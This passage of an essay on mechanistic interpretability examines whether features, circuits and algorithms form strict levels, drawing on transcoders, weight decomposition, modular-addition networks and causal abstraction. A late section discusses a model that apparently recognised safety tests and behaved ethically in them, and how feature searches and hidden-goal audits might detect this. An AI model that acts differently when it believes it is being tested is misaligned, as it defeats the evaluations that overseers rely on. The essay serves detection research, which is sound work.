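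$$\hat{y}_k = D_{1,k}\,f_1 + D_{2,k}\,f_2 + \dots + D_{k,k}\,f_k$$

where $f_j$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $j$, and $D_{j,k}$ is a table of weights that converts them into contributions at layer $k$.

The cross-layer design makes circuits much easier to follow, because networks often strengthen the same information over several layers. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks for Copenhagen's country, a version with separate features for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. Whether this computation was a small circuit or little more than a single item therefore depended on the method.

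Ameisen and colleagues point out that the shorter version may also be less accurate. In the longer one, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph can't show. One layer after an intervention, their stand-in for the model responds much as the real model does, but the differences grow as the effects spread through further layers.

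Even a simplified graph may contain hundreds of features, so researchers group them by hand into "supernodes". For example, when the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three different features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because all three promote the same later features and only the word's first letter matters here. In a text about digital cameras, there might be good reason to keep them separate. Another supernode, for Michael Jordan, included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

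Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. A later attempt, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, groups features by how they respond to specially written prompts. On two circuits for naming capitals, its groups were more interpretable than those made by sorting features by geometry. As long as people do the grouping, they may mistake their own concepts for the model's, a risk that Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*.

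The graphs are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Which features are connected?

A circuit consists of connections as well as features, and the weights alone don't show which connections matter. If feature $i$ comes before feature $j$, multiplying what $i$ writes by what $j$ reads gives a number $V_{ij}$, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. It doesn't depend on the text. Because millions of features share one residual stream, almost every pair has some connection, but many of the large ones join features that are never active together and so never affect what the model does.

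To find the connections that matter, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features occur together:

$$\frac{\mathrm{average}(f_i f_j)}{\mathrm{average}(f_j)} \times V_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the two features' activations, and the averages run over a large collection of texts. The result is zero if the features are never active together, even when $V_{ij}$ is 5, and it may be substantial if they often are, even when $V_{ij}$ is only 0.5. The top connections made much more sense after this correction, although Ameisen and colleagues warn that it can also promote connections whose virtual weights are tiny.

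So the weights fix how strongly one feature would affect another, but whether the connection belongs in a circuit depends partly on the texts. What the activations indicated in the two-neuron example also depended partly on the texts. Someone who believes in strict levels can answer that the texts only help researchers choose which connections to study. That is fair if a circuit is just a pattern of possible influences, but less convincing if a circuit is supposed to be what carries out a task, because most possible influences don't carry out any task.

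### Finding weights through features

Researchers can also use features to divide up the weights. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out that a table of weights can be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which pieces the model uses. Like adversarial parameter decomposition, their method splits a table into components that each read one direction and write another.

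The method has a new way of deciding when a component is on. It learns a list of features in the residual stream, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and uses them to switch the components, so component 12 is on exactly when feature 12 is active. Training requires the features to reconstruct the activations and the components to reproduce the output of the weights. Each component therefore has a feature that helps explain what it reads or writes.

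Cao and colleagues tested the method on one table of weights in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 57% to 68% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For components from adversarial parameter decomposition, it succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-2 Small and close to chance on the two larger models.

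The method forces features and components to match one to one. To test whether this match is meaningful, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of the weights and checked which of its features each component affected most. A judge rated how similar the paired meanings were on a scale from 1 to 3. Real pairs scored higher than random pairs by about 1.0 on GPT-2 Small and 0.6 on Qwen, but by only 0.3 on Gemma-2-2B. The correspondence therefore seems real but loose. The method also has the same problem as sparse autoencoders, in that a different random start may produce a different list of features and therefore a different list of components.

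Cao and colleagues then split all 72 tables of weights in GPT-2 Small's attention and MLP layers into 442,368 components and returned to the indirect-object circuit. Inside one of the induction heads, they found a component that detects names and a matching one that detects words following names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. They also found that an induction head and a duplicate token head feed the same components of an S-inhibition head, and that removing one pair of the S-inhibition head's components greatly weakened the attention its function depends on.

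This account describes the circuit in finer detail than a list of heads does, and it broadly agrees with what Wang and colleagues found. But it doesn't yet break the circuit into indivisible parts. The induction head had a component for "the word after a name", although the task needs "the word after John", and several components with similar behaviour are still only partly understood.

### Neither is simply the level above

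Researchers identify features and circuits partly by means of each other, although features are supposed to come first, with circuits built from them. Ameisen and colleagues label many features in the middle of a network by their connections to other features, and they decide which connections matter by which features occur together. Three features for "Digital" count as one unit because of the circuit they contribute to. Cao and colleagues identify pieces of weight by the features that are associated with them.

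Identifying features and circuits together isn't necessarily a problem. Biologists identify hearts partly by their role in circulation, and hearts still consist of cells. But the Copenhagen example shows that what counts as one feature can depend on how researchers choose to draw the circuit, whereas what counts as one cell doesn't depend on which organ they are studying. Until researchers can identify features independently of circuits, the claim that circuits are one level above features partly describes their method.

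The parts that researchers talk about map onto one another as follows:

| Pair | How they map | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and heads | One to many | Designers give each layer its own heads |
| Neurons and heads | No mapping | They are separate parts of a layer |
| Neurons and features | Many to many | A neuron responds to several things, and a feature's direction involves many neurons |
| Neurons and weight components | Many to many | A component can involve many neurons, and each neuron's weights are a sum over many components |
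| Neurons and circuits | Many to many | A circuit uses many neurons, and neurons take part in unrelated tasks |
| Heads and features | Many to many | A head carries many kinds of information, and several heads can carry the same name |
| Heads and weight components | Many to many | A head contains many components, and Bushnaq and colleagues found components that extend over several heads |
| Heads and circuits | Many to many | The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, and its induction heads also do other jobs |
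| Features and weight components | One to one in the method of Cao and colleagues, unknown otherwise | The method uses one list for both |
| Features and circuits | Many to many | A circuit contains many features, and different circuits can share them |
| Weight components and circuits | Probably many to many | A component that detects repeated words could help with many tasks |

Among the relations between features or circuits and a network's parts, only one is clearly one-to-many, and it results from the architecture. The only one-to-one relation comes from how a method was designed.

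Someone who believes in strict levels can still reasonably answer that overlap is compatible with stepwise composition. A street can be on many bus routes, and every route still consists entirely of streets. Neurons and heads fit badly, but this hardly matters because they were never plausible basic units. The right unit might be a feature together with the weights that read and write it, as Cao and colleagues propose, and circuits would then consist of such units. Self-repair is no objection if Ahmad and colleagues are right, because each part then responds according to a fixed rule, which the weights largely determine.

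This version of the hierarchy is much more defensible than one built from heads. But as in the two-neuron example, a unit that includes its own reading and writing weights already contains part of the circuit. Also, if a circuit is just whichever set of units serves a behaviour that researchers ask about, there may be one level of units with many overlapping circuits running through it, but no second level in Oppenheim and Putnam's sense.

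An experiment on GPT-2 Small could test this now, since Cao and colleagues have divided its attention and MLP weights into components without reference to any task. Researchers could assemble the indirect-object circuit from those components, including the ones in MLP blocks, and repeat the test that the original circuit failed. They would search for the most damaging sets of components and compare the effects of removing them from the circuit and from the full model. If the effects matched even in the worst cases, on new names and sentences, the circuit would consist of the listed units. If large differences remained even though the components reproduced nearly everything the model does, the behaviour would depend on something the list leaves out.

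A further test would be to measure how strongly parts respond to one another on true-or-false questions, then use the results to predict the effects of ablations in an unrelated task. If the predictions held, researchers could describe a part once and rely on that description in other tasks. If every task needed new measurements, a part's role would depend on the task as well as the weights, and researchers would need a new hierarchy of parts and roles for each task.

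## Does a network have one correct higher-level description?

A network could have one correct higher-level description, such as the algorithm it runs, even if its features, heads and circuits overlap. A strict hierarchy needs something like this single description. If several accounts of the algorithm are equally good, the uniqueness condition fails, and researchers have to choose an account before they can say what is on the level above circuits.

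The mapping between algorithms and networks can fail to be one-to-one in two ways. Different networks may run the same algorithm with different parts, which is called multiple realisation and is compatible with a hierarchy. It is a more serious problem if different algorithms fit the same network.

### Two ways to add hours

Seven hours after 8 o'clock, it is 3 o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, and researchers often train small networks to do the same kind of addition with a larger modulus.

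Many of these networks represent each number as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. If 12 is at 0° and each hour is 30°, then 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The "clock" method adds the angles to get 450°. A full turn is 360°, so this is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock.

The "pizza" method averages the positions of the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle in the direction of 225°, and doubling that angle also gives 450°, or 3 o'clock. But the method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, which has no direction, and so is the average of 2 and 8. The method therefore can't distinguish the two sums, which should be 8 and 10.

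Let $a$ and $b$ be the two numbers, $c$ a candidate answer, and $w$ the angle for one step (30° on an ordinary clock). The two methods give the candidate these scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the average from the centre. It is 0.97 for 7 and 8, 0.26 for 2 and 7, and zero for opposite numbers.

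*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported both methods in one-layer transformers that had learned addition modulo 59. A transformer with ordinary attention used the clock, as an earlier team had found. One whose attention heads gave every position equal weight used the pizza. Zhong and colleagues explain this difference by the arithmetic each method needs. The clock multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which MLP neurons can compute easily.

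Each network used several circles, with the numbers in a different order around each. Both networks answered every question correctly, so the researchers had to remove circles to see the difference. With only one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The clock network still got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on the distance between the numbers.

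Networks can also solve the task by methods besides these two. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task arranged the numbers in circles, and among transformers with two to four layers the share was about a tenth.

### One algorithm or two?

Later work disputes whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat them as two realisations of one more abstract procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour dial, the theorem lets us find 7 + 8 from two remainders. Fifteen leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4, and 3 is the only hour with both remainders.

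The exact version of this trick is impossible with 59 numbers because 59 is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use an approximate version. Each neuron is active for a set of similar candidate answers, and combining neurons that group the candidates differently leaves only one answer. The theory predicts that the number of groupings should grow roughly with the logarithm of the dial's size. The researchers confirmed this in transformers and simpler networks.

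Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025) and deny that the clock arises naturally at all. They plotted the inputs to whole groups of MLP neurons in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc. Adding two points on a circle produces this shape, so even the supposed clock network fits the pizza description.

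The disc shows that the networks are much more alike than they had seemed, at least at this stage of processing. But they still differ. Zhong and colleagues had measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the score for the correct answer was of the distance between the two numbers, and the pizza network scored 0.17 while the clock network scored 0.85. Whether this makes two algorithms or one depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. Researchers have a reason to distinguish the two if they want to predict which sums will fail after damage, but they can ignore the difference if they want to know how many circles a network needs.

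A defender of levels can accept this. The weights, the clock or pizza method, the approximate remainder procedure and the function of modular addition are ordered from most to least detailed. However, the middle two both belong to Marr's algorithmic level, so "the algorithm" doesn't refer to a single level even here.

### The same circuit at different sizes

The indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 Small has to choose "Mary" over "John", allows a similar comparison between language models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarises two earlier findings. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported that the Pythia models use a consistent circuit for the task at every size, though larger models need more components. Another team found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 share a circuit that differs from Pythia's.

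Sun and Toneva test whether two models run the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. Then they check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. They measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If both models run the same algorithm, a model's own variant should be the more similar one only about half the time.

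Each round makes one comparison for each model. If a model's own variant is closer in $s$ comparisons over $n$ rounds, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

The score is 1 for an even split and 0 when a model's own variant always wins. If the variants win 12 of the 20 comparisons in ten rounds, the score is 0.8.

To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. The average score was 0.43 when sorting programs were compared with each other and 0.01 when they were compared with counting programs. On the indirect-object task, the averages within the two families of language models were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between families was 0.13.

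These results favour stable higher levels. A description of the algorithm in a small Pythia model also applies to a model many times larger, but a list of the heads that choose the name in the small model doesn't show which heads do so in the larger one. Putnam made the same point with his example of the peg and the board, but here researchers can test it. Wimsatt would call such a level a peak of predictability. The results are also compatible with realisation by parts, since each model's own parts can still determine what it does.

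The results offer less support for the claim that a network has only one correct description. The method needs a circuit to start from, because researchers have to know which parts they can safely alter. Sun and Toneva also define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail, because they found that a definition without one gives absurd results. Two models, such as the clock and pizza networks, can therefore be equivalent under a coarse description and different under a finer one. Finding one description that fits many networks also doesn't rule out that each network fits many other descriptions.

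### Forty-five thousand explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to count all the explanations that fit a single network. They trained the network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively.

Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler steps. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. Both always give the right answer, but when both inputs are 1, both checks succeed in the first algorithm and both fail in the second, so the algorithms describe different intermediate steps.

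Méloux and colleagues searched in two ways, which correspond to how interpretability researchers usually work. First, they looked for circuits that compute XOR by themselves and then interpreted the neurons in them. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that pass every interchange intervention. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments, with some for each algorithm.

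One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds the two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If activations above 0.5 count as "true", the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1, but if the threshold is 1.5, it computes whether both are. The interpretations of the other neurons have to fit this choice, which rules out many combinations but leaves many others.

Larger networks were more ambiguous. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which they found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced both counts, though the effect levelled off after about four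 operations. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which must do a huge number of tasks with the same parts.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers when run alone, but this doesn't show that the whole network relies on it. Circuits also didn't have to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only in connections that do nothing. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, and the noise test in the later Causal Abstraction Error does roughly that. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would help much, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron.

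A stricter test would remove explanations that are wrong, but some ties would remain because both explanations are right, as with models A and B of the three-input network. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions. Only these ties count against uniqueness, and we can't tell from the figure of 45,543 how many there are.

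### Any algorithm in any network

The theorem about unrestricted translations that Geiger and colleagues discuss comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
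2. Two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, there are some activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for real networks. They also prove that, assuming exact arithmetic, transformers almost always meet the second condition before training. The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual inputs, as interchange interventions do.

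The Dallas sentence illustrates why the theorem holds. Suppose a model has memorised an answer for every sentence and never represents a state. By the second condition, its activations on the Dallas sentence differ from those on every other sentence, so a complicated enough map can label them "Texas". If a researcher changes the label to "California", the map has to turn the new label back into activations. It can use activations that lead to "Sacramento", which exist by the third condition. The experiment then comes out as if the model had computed the state, although only the map relates cities to states.

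Sutter and colleagues showed that maps like this can be found in practice by training some. One experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's only intermediate variable recorded which of the two names the sentence repeats. They used a small reversible neural network with eight layers as the alignment map.

For the largest model, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training and even before it, when the weights were random, although the model only started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. A network with random weights doesn't meet the fifth condition, so these results go beyond what the theorem guarantees.

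The researchers also returned to the task of judging whether two pairs of objects share a relation. With linear maps, the variables for "this pair matches" seemed to fade in the third layer. More powerful maps recovered them almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher who had used linear maps to locate the comparison in the network would therefore have to ask how much the result depended on the choice of map.

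One algorithm for this task, which starts by copying the first object, still scored near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. Geiger and colleagues stress that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to learn, but that was true only for this algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues also see a benefit in the theorem, because its proof in effect gives a method for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm we choose, if we can build the map. But since the method works for every algorithm, it can't show which one the network would use without our intervention. With no limit on maps, we can't identify one algorithm as the correct description, or even rule any out.

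### Three ways to limit the maps

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. On the indirect-object task, the score with linear maps rose roughly in line with the largest model's own ability, as a measure of what the model has learned should. This restriction assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but they mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a direction for each symbol and the *size* of the activation for its position, which linear maps would miss.

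Linear maps may also have learned part of the task, since Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy. Allowing only linear maps still doesn't leave a single correct description, because the maps for models A and B only add numbers together and are therefore both linear.

Another remedy is to weigh accuracy against complexity by reporting the score for a range of maps, from simple to elaborate. For the largest Pythia model, simpler maps became good enough as training went on, which a single score from a powerful map would not show. But nobody knows how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. If one algorithm scores 95% with a linear map and another scores 100% with a two-layer map, there is no agreed way to decide which algorithm the network runs. Researchers had the same argument years ago about probes, which are classifiers trained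 to read a property from a network's activations, and never settled it.

The third remedy is to test whether a map works on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their powerful map's score fell sharply. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general variable in the model. This test seems the most valuable of the three because it catches the imaginary geography map from the Dallas example without assuming anything about how networks store information.

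Testing descriptions on new inputs also has a drawback, because someone has to decide which new inputs count. A model might use one method for common names and another for rare ones. A description that is correct for common names would then fail the test if the new names were rare. Geiger and colleagues accept that the standard depends on what people want to predict. Researchers usually also want to know what a model will do in unfamiliar situations or after further training, and different descriptions may be better guides to each. This is close to the pluralism of Williams and colleagues. Like the other remedies, this one cannot always decide between descriptions, since models A and B are both right about every possible input.

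### Several procedures at once

The competing descriptions discussed so far have all been of a single process. A network may also run several processes for the same task, in which case it uses more than one algorithm. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this is normal for language models, which they call a "motley mix of mechanisms". Training does little to limit how many mechanisms a model develops, so useful ones accumulate and work in parallel.

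Their examples include how Claude adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the answer at around 92. Others determine how it ends, including one that computes the last digit, 5. The estimate and the last digit together point to 95, though neither is enough alone. Factual recall can work similarly. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, while the name promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin fits the same pattern.

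The mixture can even change during a single task. Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, represents which squares hold the current player's discs. It also has narrow rules for particular situations, and neurons that respond to how late it is in the game and make the moves common at that stage more likely. Towards the end of a game, the model seems to rely less on its representation of the board. The researchers who noticed this suggested that simpler rules take less computation once few moves are left. If they are right, the best description of the model may change between move 10 and move 55.

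In other cases, a network has a good mechanism, but a worse one has more influence on the output. Beckmann and Queloz describe work on syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly. The models were still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, because mechanisms that respond to the content outweighed the circuit.

Parallel mechanisms are compatible with uniqueness, because the one correct description might list them all and state how much each contributes. They are harder to reconcile with stepwise composition. A memorised association may be little more than a link between two features, while the general method working alongside it is a whole circuit. A behaviour that depends on both has parts of quite different kinds, much as blood consists of cells and water. Beckmann and Queloz's hierarchy of mechanisms, with memorisation at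 the bottom and general principles at the top, ranks them by generality, and the mechanisms at the top don't contain the ones below.

Researchers can often tell parallel mechanisms from rival descriptions by damaging the network. If Claude has separate mechanisms for the size and the last digit of a sum, disabling the last-digit mechanism should produce answers like 93 or 96, and disabling the size mechanism should produce answers like 45 or 135. Models A and B would fail this kind of test because they share the second hidden unit, so no experiment can remove one and leave the other intact. Beckmann and Queloz report that another team separated mechanisms on a larger scale by removing the weights that matter on only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage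 it was given.

### How to decide between rival accounts

Suppose two teams study how a large model names state capitals and arrive at different algorithms. They could agree in advance to use equally simple maps. Each team would also fit its map to an untrained copy of the model, where a high score would show that the map itself was computing the answer. Each team would then predict the effects of interventions chosen by the other, on cities that neither had used. Some interventions should damage the model, since the clock and pizza networks gave the same answers until researchers removed most of their circles. Others could train the model a little further to test which account better predicts the changes.

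If one account predicted better than the other in nearly every test, and the same happened for many other behaviours, it would seem plausible that a network has one correct description at a given level of detail. If each account did well where the other did badly, the model would probably be running two procedures, and a description that combined them should predict better than either account alone.

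Finally, both accounts might predict everything equally well. The teams could then look for a simple translation between them. If they found one, the two accounts would be a single account in two notations, which is consistent with strict levels. If the only translations were as contrived as the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, the model would have two correct descriptions with neither above the other, as the three-input network does when its variables are not transformed.

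## Which interpretability practices need a strict ordering

Some interpretability work relies heavily on the five conditions for a strict hierarchy, often implicitly, and some doesn't need them at all. Similarly, having two equally good descriptions of a network is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which algorithm it runs, but matters much less to someone who only wants it to stop giving a certain kind of answer.

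### The search for true features

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder and treat its latents as the model's own features assume that there is only one correct set of features and that it lies at a bottom level of description. If they are wrong, they can keep producing better dictionaries without getting closer to a correct one.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few latents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team considers this a mistake. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but seemed unrealistic, and it wasn't clear what a lower but nonzero error meant. If there is a definite list of features to find, a falling error suggests that researchers are approaching it. Otherwise, it shows only that the newest dictionary reconstructs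 activations a little better than the last.

The team learned more by using the autoencoders on practical tasks. Their prediction that classifiers built from latents would cope better with unfamiliar data mostly turned out to be false. But the autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had been looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it can recall any facts about a person or place. This exploratory use doesn't require a unique dictionary, because a latent that leads researchers to a real effect is useful even if another dictionary would have divided the activations differently.

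Some researchers now think that neurons are easier to interpret than the field assumed when it began looking for other units. Cammarata, who also worked on *Zoom In*, proposes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition, including the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He now reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model has later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) similarly find that the MLP neurons of language models are predictable and can be described concisely. One of these neurons relates to Colorado but has a rare "Tornado mode".

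Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is correct, neurons are again a serious candidate for the bottom level, alongside latents and parameter components. That would help anyone who wants legible units, but it wouldn't show that a network can be legibly divided in only one way. The result for InceptionV1 also suggests that some architectures may come closer to a strict hierarchy than others.

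### Building upwards from circuits

Someone who studies circuits first and hopes to assemble them into larger structures later needs stepwise composition. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes circuits that seem to contain everything a behaviour requires. The researchers trained small language models in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons near the start of the model detect quotation marks and tell single ones from double ones. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted just the circuit's few connections.

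In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao, who worked on these models, compares them with the indirect-object circuit. Each head in that circuit has 64 channels, whereas the new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons in total. Gao hopes researchers can work up to an interpretable GPT-1 and learn from studying it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

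If stepwise composition fails, a large collection of circuits could leave out much of what the model does even if every circuit is right. A behaviour might depend on weak influences from thousands of parts that belong to no circuit. Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the isolated circuits, and OpenAI says that large parts of what these models compute remain uninterpreted.

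For many purposes, an explanation only needs to include everything important. It can mix whole circuits with individual neurons, much as a recipe can list both stock and salt. Researchers need strict stepwise composition only if they intend to describe the model entirely in terms of circuits.

### Finding a function and editing it there

Researchers often ablate parts of a network until some ability disappears, and then try to change the ability by rewriting the parts responsible. This requires a strong form of realisation by parts, in which a small group of parts fixes the function regardless of what the rest of the network is doing. The weaker condition, that the whole network and its input fix the function, holds almost trivially because the weights and input together fix the output.

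In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task, and found a group of components that seemed to carry it out. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too. Editing only those components might have changed the model's answers in one format but not in another.

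Self-repair creates a similar risk. Suppose a company wants a model to forget a private person's address, and rewrites three heads that retrieve it. If other heads can still retrieve the address when the question is in French, the edit has removed only one way of retrieving it. The company could discover this by testing the edit on many kinds of question. But then its evidence that the edit works would come from those tests, which it could also have used to check ordinary retraining.

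### Concluding that something is missing

Researchers look for a feature that would indicate an unwanted tendency, don't find it, and conclude that the model lacks the tendency. This practice is one of the most tempting for safety, and it depends on strict ordering more than any other.

In 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of such behaviour fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action in them. Suppose a company worries that its next model does the same. Its researchers train a sparse autoencoder, search the latents for anything related to being tested, and find nothing.

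This is weak evidence if the tendency doesn't correspond to any single latent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early because of how its many rules interact, although nothing in the program represents that aim. A model might likewise behave better in tests because of dozens of separate habits, such as being careful with tidy, artificial-looking scenarios.

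If the model has a feature that represents being tested, the dictionary may still not include it. Anthropic's researchers suspect that even dictionaries with millions of latents miss most of a model's features, and Google DeepMind notes that larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error.

Researchers may also overlook the feature because the dictionary has split it across several latents. Just as a dictionary of coloured shapes can lack a latent for "blue", a dictionary might have no latent for "being tested", only latents for invented company names, multiple-choice questions and requests that seem too convenient, each of which looks harmless. This would be a failure of uniqueness, and it could happen even with a dictionary that leaves nothing out.

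Some invented numbers show how much these doubts matter. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has the tendency. Let $d$ be the probability that the search would find it if it were there. If researchers never report a feature that doesn't exist, then after an unsuccessful search the probability is

$$P(\text{tendency} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

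Suppose $p$ is 20%, and there is an 80% chance that the tendency corresponds to a feature, a 50% chance that the dictionary then includes it, and a 70% chance that researchers then recognise it. Multiplying the last three probabilities gives a $d$ of 0.28, and the unsuccessful search lowers the probability of the tendency only from 20% to about 15%. If the dictionary included just 1% of such features, the probability would fall only to 19.9%. With a complete and correct list of units, $d$ might be 0.98, and the probability would fall to about 0.5%.

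The company could improve its case without assuming a complete list by training the tendency into some copies of the model and asking researchers who don't know which copies have it to find out. Google DeepMind describes such an experiment, in which one team gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers practised extracting it. If these searches succeeded 90% of the time, a failed search on the real model would lower the probability that it has the tendency from 20% to about 2.4%. This assumes that natural tendencies are as easy to find as planted ones, which may well be false, but the success rate for planted ones would at least be measured.

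Finding a single feature does not require a strict ordering. If researchers find a latent that represents being tested and show that changing it changes the model's behaviour, they have learned something important even if the rest of the dictionary is a mess.

### Adding up explanations of single inputs

An attribution graph explains how a model answered one prompt. Researchers can combine many graphs into an account of the model only if the graphs use the same variables, which again requires uniqueness. They also need stepwise composition, so that everything important appears in at least one graph.

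In the three-input network from the discussion of causal abstraction, one team could correctly explain some inputs with model A and another could correctly explain other inputs with model B, but their explanations wouldn't combine into one causal model. The teams could solve this by going back to the three hidden units. The equivalent in a language model would be to find one set of units that works for every prompt, which is again the search for basic units.

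A mathematician who replied to Gao's essay asked more generally whether researchers might explain every small region of the data and still have no explanation that covers all of it. Nobody knows how often this happens in large models, so for now it is safer to present a set of graphs as individual cases. They can still be very informative about the behaviour they cover.

### Work that needs no hierarchy

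Testing an algorithm by causal abstraction requires none of the five conditions, but it does require limits on the alignment map. Without those limits, almost any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto a network that solves the task. If an algorithm passes the test, a researcher can say that the network runs it, but can say that the network runs no other algorithm only if uniqueness also holds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* cites causal abstraction as a sign that the field is becoming more pluralist, because causal abstraction allows high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network to serve different goals.

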